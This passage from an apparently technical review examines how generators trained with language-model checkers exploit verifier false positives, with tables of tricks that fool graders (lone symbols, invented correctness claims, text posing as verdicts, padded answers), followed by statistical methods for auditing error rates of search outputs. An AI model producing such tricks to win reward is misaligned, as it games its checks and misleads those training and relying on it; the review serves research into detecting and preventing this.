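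Much of that improvement may not come from the fragments. Multi-sub RM starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained only on the 160,000 graded answers. It accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, although the two models also had different prompts.

The researchers tested the repair only offline, on fixed responses, and report no training run that used a retrained checker as the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training, describes a similar repair that Li, Wu and Liu tested during training. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repaired checkers prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found text that the repaired checkers accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

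### Rules, written judgments and bare verdicts

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares model-based checkers with rule-based ones, which use hand-written code to parse the final answer and test whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. In maths, more than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers. On a set of science questions, three popular rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

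Model-based checkers recover many of these answers but introduce new errors. Huang and colleagues designed 13 families of wrong response, two of them based on tricks that a generator had discovered in training. They tested each family on 471 maths problems with 16 such checkers. The table groups 12 of the families into classes. The last column is for xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

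| What the response contains | Highest false-positive rate among 16 checkers | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|
| A lone symbol | 44.4% | 0.2% |
| A long string of random characters | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| A claim to be correct, with an invented reason | 77.9% | 1.1% |
| A claim to be correct, attributed to an AI's expertise | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Words of approval, single or repeated | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Text posing as an instruction or a finished verdict | 41.6% | 0.9% |
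| Web-page or Markdown markup | 26.3% | 0.6% |
| Mathematical typesetting or look-alike characters | 24.4% | 0.2% |

The 77.9% comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 37.8% of the same claims, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted none.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why xVerify held up. First, it gives only a verdict, so it has no written reasoning to mislead it, as can happen with checkers that write theirs out. Second, training only on right-or-wrong labels may teach a model to ignore surface features. In one of their examples, a checker that wrote out its reasoning was given a reference answer of 0.3 and a response consisting of a single bracket. It described the response as a set containing 0.3, argued that such a set is equivalent to the number, and accepted it.

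The results of Zhao, Liu and colleagues count against the first reason. Their general-purpose checkers also gave bare verdicts, but Llama 3 70B still accepted four in five contentless responses. Both robust checkers that Huang and colleagues tested belong to the xVerify family, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of bare verdicts from the effect of xVerify's training.

The two studies also seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 66.8% of contentless responses in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' tests but only 0.4% of lone symbols in Huang and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain the difference. Huang and colleagues did not show the question to general-purpose models and told them to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed the question, and when they removed it, the same model's rate fell below 5% on four of their five test sets. A false-positive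 rate therefore applies to a specific model and prompt, and needs to be measured again if either changes.

### Training reward and a reference

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, using several checkers as rewards. In each run, a rule-based checker judged each response first, and a model-based checker judged it again if the rules rejected it. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o judge them for comparison with the training reward.

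The generator averaged 55.0% on six maths benchmarks when trained with rules alone, and 57.3% when a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before any fine-tuning, was added as a second checker. The researchers then fine-tuned that model on judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, which made it more accurate on the answers the rules had rejected. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the generator trained with this more accurate checker reached only 55.6% at its best.

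After about 450 training steps, the training reward rose sharply away from GPT-4o's reference, which later fell steeply. The generator had learned to write either a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. The same happened after about 400 steps on another set of maths problems and after about 200 on science questions. The generator trained on science questions scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, no better than its 36.4% before training, while rules alone had raised its score to 41.4%.

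The gap between the two rewards gives a lower limit on how often the checker rewarded wrong responses. If p is the share of responses that are correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

gap = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

The first term is the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. On the science questions, the gap reached about 0.2. If GPT-4o judged the responses correctly, at least about a fifth of them were wrong but still earned a reward. The true share may have been higher, because GPT-4o accepted some responses with no content in tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues.

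In a run with xVerify-3B as the second checker, the gap never exceeded 0.004, and the generator's score on competition problems peaked at the end of training. This is stronger evidence than the table of pattern rates because the generator had 550 steps to find a weakness, though it comes from a single run with one generator.

### Formatting and padding

Formatting more often causes a correct answer to fail than a wrong one to pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers. The audit also found that, even with no language model involved, one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, an error in any counting problem.

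Huang and colleagues' markup tests do not isolate the effect of layout, because their marked-up responses also contain a claim to be correct or a ready-made verdict. Either could have influenced the checker.

Padding exploits checkers that reward what a response includes without penalising what it should have left out. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied padding in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where software can compute the correct answer exactly. Access rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A language model explains each decision by citing the features it identifies as causes, and a program computes which features actually caused the decision.

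The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The checker's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In two runs, the number of features cited grew from between five and six to between seven and nine. One late explanation cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. When the exact score was the reward, the true score rose to 0.871 on average.

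Arunkumar and colleagues could have predicted this before training. They built pairs of explanations of known quality and found that the checker preferred the worse one 21% of the time. The checker was also "optimistic", meaning that it scored explanations too high on average. For the same amount of misranking, optimistic checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as ones that scored too low. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the checker did harm in all ten repetitions, but much less than in the original runs, and they could not explain the difference. Claude Haiku, the one language model they tested as a judge, did no measurable harm.

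This experiment concerns explanations of decisions, not answers to questions, so its rates do not carry over to answer checkers. The same mechanism could still apply, because a response that lists several answers also benefits when the checker ignores the extra ones.

### Hedged answers

A hedged response covers several possibilities by listing candidate answers or by making the answer depend on a condition. There is little evidence that checkers accept such responses. Neither the ten responses of Zhao, Liu and colleagues nor the 13 families of Huang and colleagues include one. Designers of factual question sets have published rules for grading vague or contradictory answers, but without data on how often checkers accept hedged answers.

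Graders use different rules to decide whether an answer is correct. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, has a grader that marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question where it accepts answers from 115,000 to 124,000, it marks "more than 50k" as not attempted. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) marks an answer correct only if it adds nothing that contradicts the reference. By contrast, the grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the correct one and is instructed to ignore linguistic cues.

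Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, the reference answer is 1932, and the response is "either 1931 or 1932". The response should fail under the *Cortex* rule but could pass under the rule that accepts answers that "cover" the correct one. Even when the rule is strict, a checker may not follow it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues told their general-purpose checkers to reject any response that was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, but many of them still accepted a blank space.

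Uncertain wording alone seems to lower scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models graded job-interview answers, and all seven gave hedged versions lower average scores than confident ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. But the hedged answers differed from the confident ones only in tone and did not offer alternatives.

Conditional answers are also rare unless something encourages them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But when models answered questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing. A long search still has many chances to draw a hedged response that the checker accepts.

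### Why accuracy figures miss these patterns

Developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on responses from models that are trying to answer. These models may often open with a phrase like the ones Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested, but they almost never stop there. If one response in 10,000 consisted only of such a phrase, a test set of 2,500 responses would probably contain none, and one that fooled the checker would lower measured accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

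Training draws far more samples. The runs by Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, so a pattern that occurs in one of every 10,000 responses would appear about 370 times in 450 steps even if it never became more common. Training also makes the pattern more likely each time the checker accepts it.

Contentless responses can spread quickly in a simplified model of training, where the generator produces each kind of response in proportion to how many of that kind the checker accepted in the previous round. If the checker accepts 30% of honest attempts and 90% of contentless responses, the ratio of contentless to honest responses triples every round. If one in 10,000 responses is contentless at the start, 40% are after eight rounds and 66% after nine. Real training takes smaller steps, and honest attempts improve along the way. Contentless responses spread only if the checker accepts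 them more often than honest attempts, which happens most easily on problems the generator rarely solves.

### Which errors do the most harm

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the generator can find the error and reproduce it. Their clearest evidence is an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty checkers. When a certain common word triggered acceptance of any response containing it, the models solved 0.6% of problems in one attempt, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was a polite opening word, the share solved levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The damage grew with how often the trigger appeared initially and how much more reward it earned than other responses.

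Errors usually do less damage when the generator cannot learn to exploit them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the trained model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

The runs by Huang and colleagues fit the survey's conclusion. The untrained version of their small checker accepted 23.6% of lone symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version, but they saw no exploitation when they used the untrained version as the reward. They suspect that their generator was too weak to find the flaw. A stronger generator might find it, so a run without exploitation shows only that one generator did not exploit the checker.

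The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and only seven tested defences against exploitable false positives during training.

Gupta and Joshi also note that audits on fixed responses may understate how often a generator in training produces exploitable errors, and that nobody has measured this difference directly. They base this partly on Zhou and colleagues' finding, made outside training, that verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), from November, two months after their survey's cutoff, partly addresses this by auditing each judge with the same settings that it later uses as a reward. The study introduces a family of patterns so that they make up about 4% of the generator's responses, and requires that the judge accept at least one of them about 10% of the time. This yields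 roughly one wrongly rewarded response per training step. But the audited patterns are fixed strings, so the audit does not measure the false-positive rate on what the generator later writes.

A checker's errors can't be detected from a rising reward alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q). If training raises p from 50% to 60% and q from 10% to 30%, the reward rises but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

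They also prove that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone, even if the record includes every response, verdict and gradient, because the record would be the same if all the accepted responses were correct. Detecting it takes outside knowledge of what a correct answer is. Zhao, Liu and colleagues could tell by reading the responses, since an opening phrase is clearly not an answer. Detecting subtler errors requires labels from an audit of accepted responses. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, feeding such labels for some of the responses back into training reduced the number of accepted errors and increased the number of correct responses.

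## Estimating the error rate from a small number of labels

The Hard2Verify annotators needed 90 minutes per solution, and at that rate grading 300 proofs would take 450 hours of expert time. Suppose a developer has one generator, one verifier and enough expert time for 300 labels. For each problem, the search draws up to 32 candidates and returns the first one that the verifier accepts.

### Label what the search returns

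The developer should run the search at the N that users will get and label its outputs. Drawing and checking candidates takes computing time but no labels, so 300 labels measure the error rate as precisely at 3,200 draws as at 32. Labels on typical samples would be much less informative. In the schoolbook example, the verifier accepted 26 of 100 candidates, so 300 labelled samples would include only about 78 accepted ones.

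It helps to group the outputs by the number of attempts they took, as Rao and colleagues did. The table shows a made-up audit of 100 random outputs from each group.

| First acceptance at draw | Share of all outputs | Labels | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 70% | 100 | 4 |
| 3–8 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 9–32 | 10% | 100 | 45 |

Of the 300 labelled outputs, 69 (23%) are wrong. This overstates the error rate among selected outputs because the audit overrepresents late acceptances. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.7 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 45% = 11.3%. The rates from NVIDIA's olympiad audit would need the same weighting.

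The same labels also give the error rate for shorter searches. A search limited to 2 draws returns only the first group, so its selected error rate is 4%. With a limit of 8 draws, the rate is (2.8 + 4)/0.9, or 7.6%.

Labeling equal numbers of outputs from each group makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise, with a 95% margin of about 3.3 percentage points compared with 3.6 for 300 outputs drawn at random. It helps more with the late acceptances. A random sample would include only about 30 of them, and the margin on their 45% error rate would be 18 points instead of 10. If only the overall rate matters, the best number of labels for each group is proportional to its share of outputs times √(e(1 − e)), where e is a guess at its error rate. Here that means 154, 90 and 56 labels, with a margin of 3.0 points.

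If the search returns the top-scoring candidate, the developer can group outputs by score. The highest scores need their own group because errors there determine what a long search returns.

### Many values of N from one pool

A ranker may return a different candidate each time the pool grows, so measuring each N separately would require new labels. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula that avoids this. It takes N scored and labelled candidates for one problem and gives the accuracy of best-of-k for every k up to N:

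accuracy of best-of-k = Σ α_i × C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k), summed over i from 0 to N − k

The candidates are indexed from 0 in order of decreasing score. α_i is 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. A random set of k candidates returns candidate i if it contains candidate i and its other k − 1 members are among the N − i − 1 candidates with lower scores. The formula counts these sets and divides by the total number of sets.

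For example, let the labels of four candidates be wrong, right, right, wrong, from the highest score to the lowest.

| k | Weight on each candidate, from the top | Best-of-k accuracy | Chance that the k candidates include a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 3/6, 2/6, 1/6, 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 100% |

The developer then averages the results over problems. If several candidates have the same score, each gets the average label of its tied group.

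Singhi and colleagues had answer keys for their maths and science problems, so they could label pools of up to 256 solutions automatically. An expert needs to label only the top candidates, because they carry most of the weight. With 64 candidates, the top 10 carry 95.7% of the weight for best-of-16, so labelling them determines best-of-16 accuracy on that problem to within 4.3 percentage points. For best-of-32, labelling the top five determines it to within 2.6 points.

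A similar calculation works for search that returns a random accepted candidate. If the verifier accepts m of the N candidates and w of those are wrong, a search over k of the N candidates, drawn at random, returns an answer with probability 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k), and that answer is wrong with probability w/m. For example, suppose there are two problems with 16 candidates each, and the verifier accepts 12 candidates on the easy one, all correct, and two on the hard one, one of them wrong. The selected error rate across the two problems is 7% for k = 1, 16% for k = 4 and 25% for k = 16.

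These estimates get less reliable as k approaches N. At k = N, the ranker's estimate depends on a single candidate per problem. The curve may look smooth even where it is imprecise, because neighbouring points share most of their candidates.

### How precise a few hundred labels are

If an audit of n independent outputs finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no errors in n labels about 5% of the time. The table shows this limit and the 95% confidence interval when 8% of the labelled outputs are wrong.

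| Labels | Highest plausible rate if none are wrong | Interval if 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 1% to 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% to 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% to 12% |

Comparing two verifiers takes more labels than measuring one. To detect the difference between selected error rates of 5% and 10% 80% of the time, the developer would need about 430 labels for each verifier. The developer can use fewer labels by running both verifiers on the same candidates and labeling only the problems on which they return different answers, because identical answers add nothing to the difference in error rates.

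Picking the best of many settings on one small label budget tends to understate the chosen setting's error rate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If a developer labels 100 outputs for each of ten verifier prompts, and all ten have a true error rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate will average about 5%. The developer should label fresh outputs for the chosen prompt before reporting its rate.

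The intervals in the table assume independent outputs. Outputs for the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information. Suppose the 300 labels cover 30 problems with 10 outputs each, and the correlation between two outputs for the same problem is 0.3. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges then gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7 effective labels per problem and 81 in total. At an error rate of 10%, the margin would be 6.5 points instead of 3.4. For search that returns one answer per problem, labeling one output on each of 300 problems is usually better.

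If the labels include several outputs per problem, the developer can calculate the interval by *bootstrapping* over problems. A program draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the labels for each problem it draws, and recalculates the weighted error rate. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* used this method for its error rates. The bootstrap fails when the audit finds no errors, because every round then gives zero. In that case the developer should use 3/n as the upper limit, where n is the effective number of labels.

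### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

A language model could grade thousands of outputs and leave the experts to check only some of them. Let e be the selected error rate. Let h be the auditor's *hit rate*, the share of wrong outputs that it marks wrong, and g its *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that it marks wrong. The share of all outputs that it marks wrong is then

r = he + g(1 − e)

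Solving for e gives

e = (r − g)/(h − g)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, for failure rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to accuracy.

Suppose an auditor marks 11.5% of 2,000 selected outputs as wrong. On typical samples, it flagged 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones. The corrected estimate of the error rate is (11.5 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 12.2%.

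That estimate is too low if the search tends to select mistakes that also mislead the auditor. If the auditor catches only 40% of the wrong answers among the selected outputs, the true error rate is (11.5 − 2)/(40 − 2), or 25%. If the hit rate on selected outputs is h′ instead of h, the corrected estimate equals the true rate times (h′ − g)/(h − g), which is 38/78 here.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the outputs under test and the human-labelled outputs contain different shares of correct answers. In their simulations, three other estimators that used human labels became biased in that case. But Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates on correct and on wrong answers do not change between the two sets. Search breaks this assumption by changing which wrong answers the auditor sees.

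*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where correcting for judge errors made a comparison less accurate because the error rates differed between two sets of answers. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.09 on Gemma's answers and by 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction, which used one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The correction divides by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it magnifies any mismatch in error rates when that difference is small.

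Correcting this by measuring h and g on selected outputs requires expert labels on a random sample of those outputs, and those labels already give a direct estimate of the error rate. The table compares the options for the auditor in the example, with 300 expert labels, 2,000 audited outputs and a true error rate of 25%.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 4.9 |
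| Auditor's verdicts, corrected with h and g from the expert labels | 8.9 |
| Expert labels adjusted by the auditor's verdicts | 4.3 |

The correction is less precise than the expert labels alone, because it divides the uncertainty in h and g by a difference of only 0.38. If an auditor is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs and can grade an unlimited number, the analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that the correction beats direct use of the labels only if

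q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² < e(1 − e)

where q is the auditor's accuracy. It has to exceed 88% when a quarter of the outputs are wrong and 96% when 5% are. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people choose the better of two responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

The method in the table's last row is *prediction-powered inference*. It starts from the experts' figure and adjusts it according to whether their sample looked unusual to the auditor:

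e = E + λ(R − r_E)

The estimated error rate is E − λ(r_E − R), where E is the share of the labelled outputs that the experts mark wrong, r_E is the share of the same outputs that the auditor marks wrong, and R is the share of the whole set that the auditor marks wrong. The weight λ depends on how closely the auditor's verdicts follow the experts', and is 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose the experts mark 26.7% of their sample wrong, while the auditor marks 13% of that sample and 11.5% of the whole set wrong. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of bad outputs than the whole set, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate falls to 25.8%.

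Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those tested, but it also needs labels on outputs from the system under test. In the biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 points that excluded the true difference of 4.8.

The correction can give impossible results when the sample is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often language models recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one set of films, it estimated one of the judge's error rates from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

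Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide for the estimated accuracy, using a judge that has a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 70% and accepts 30% of the answers. This judge would accept 30% if all the answers were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero. When the same judge accepts half of the answers, the estimated accuracy is 33%, and their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

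An interval for a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in h and g. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a bootstrap. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled the papers, drew new values for the two rates and applied the correction again. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes the same rates for all 65,704 pairs.

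### Forecasting a longer search

Sometimes the developer wants to know the error rate of a search that would take too long to run. Iyengar forecasts success from a pilot run, typically with 8 to 64 labelled samples per problem. The method estimates how the generator's success rate varies across problems and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, then puts these estimates into the success formulas.

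The table compares its average error with that of a power law, a simple curve fitted to the pilot's results. Errors are in percentage points and cover every N from the end of the pilot to the largest tested.

| What the method forecasts | Largest N | Iyengar's method | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and programming contests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Programming contests, public tests as verifier | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
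| HumanEval, original tests as verifier | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Software bugs, fixes above a score threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Software bugs, top-scoring fix | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Maths and programming contests, at least one right answer | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The power law does badly when the verifier's precision limits success, because the fitted curve keeps rising. Iyengar's method does worse than the power law when no verifier is involved and on top-scoring fixes, where the result depends on the few highest scores.

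The method was much better at choosing between search settings than at forecasting. On maths problems with a simulated verifier, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the setting it chose was on average only 0.54 points worse than the best one. Most of the forecast error was the same for every setting, so it didn't change their ranking. A developer with a small pilot can trust the method's ranking of settings more than its predicted rates.

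The pilots in the table's first row had 32 samples for each of 268 problems, or 8,576 labels per generator, all supplied by answer keys and tests. A developer with 300 expert labels can save many of them by labelling only accepted candidates, because success in the formula for accept-or-reject search depends on the share of candidates the verifier accepts, which can be measured without labels, and the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

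The pilot still provides few labels for the hardest problems. If the verifier accepts 1% of the candidates for a problem, 32 draws include no accepted candidate 72% of the time, so the pilot usually yields nothing to label. But a search with 1,000 draws will almost always return an answer to that problem. Wrong answers are most common on these problems, and forecasting their error rate means guessing from easier ones.

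The pilot also needs to use the generator that users will get. Iyengar forecast the results of 175 software agents from only the oldest ones. When the pilot was small, all the methods greatly underestimated success because later agents were much stronger.

### Errors too rare for the pilot

A pilot can miss a rare class of wrong answers that get the highest scores. If one sample in 10,000 is such an answer, a pilot of 300 samples contains none 97% of the time, but a search with 10,000 draws returns one 63% of the time. When the pilot contains none, no curve fitted to it can reveal them.

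Researchers can estimate some rare behaviours of language models without seeing them in a sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which ordinary sampling can't measure. One approach it describes splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one output in ten reaches a first danger score, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for five levels, the final probability is 1 in 100,000. Each step needs only a few hundred samples.

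*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that a model gives a specific output to each test query, which is informative even when the output never appears. The paper successfully forecasts, from the pattern of the highest probabilities, how often queries in a larger set would cross a threshold that no test query had reached. Forecasts based on a log-normal curve severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur, because the curve slightly underestimated the extreme values.

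Both methods need a target that a program can recognise or score, such as a particular harmful sentence. A new kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts provides no such target, because nobody knows in advance what it looks like and recognising it takes an expert. The methods could still help with known weaknesses. For example, if a verifier accepts a certain empty phrase, the developer can calculate how likely the generator is to write it, even if the phrase is too rare to appear in a pilot.

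For other errors, the developer has to run the longer search and label a new sample of its outputs.

### What to report

An error rate measured on outputs selected by search is hard to interpret without the details of the search and the audit. The table lists the details to report, using the first audit as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Up to 32 draws per problem, and the share of problems with no accepted answer |
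| Selection rule | Returns the first accepted candidate |
| Generator and verifier | Exact versions, prompts and any score threshold |
| Definition of "wrong" | A wrong final answer, or a right one with an invalid step |
| Auditor | Experts who did not know the number of attempts, and how often two of them disagreed |
| Sample | 100 random outputs from each of three groups, weighted by the groups' shares |
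| Rate and interval | 11.3% (8% to 15%), from one output per problem |

The report should include the share of problems with no answer, because a verifier can lower its error rate on selected outputs by rejecting more of them. It should also give the error rate of each group, since users with harder problems will see more late acceptances.

If a language model did the auditing, Fiedler recommends stating whether the figures are raw or corrected, where the labels for the correction came from, and the judge's error rates with their intervals. A comparison of two systems should give those rates for each system. The report should also list the sources of uncertainty the interval covers, such as the choice of problems, the human labels or repeated runs of the judge. When the judge's error rates are high or differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method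 with the most favourable result.
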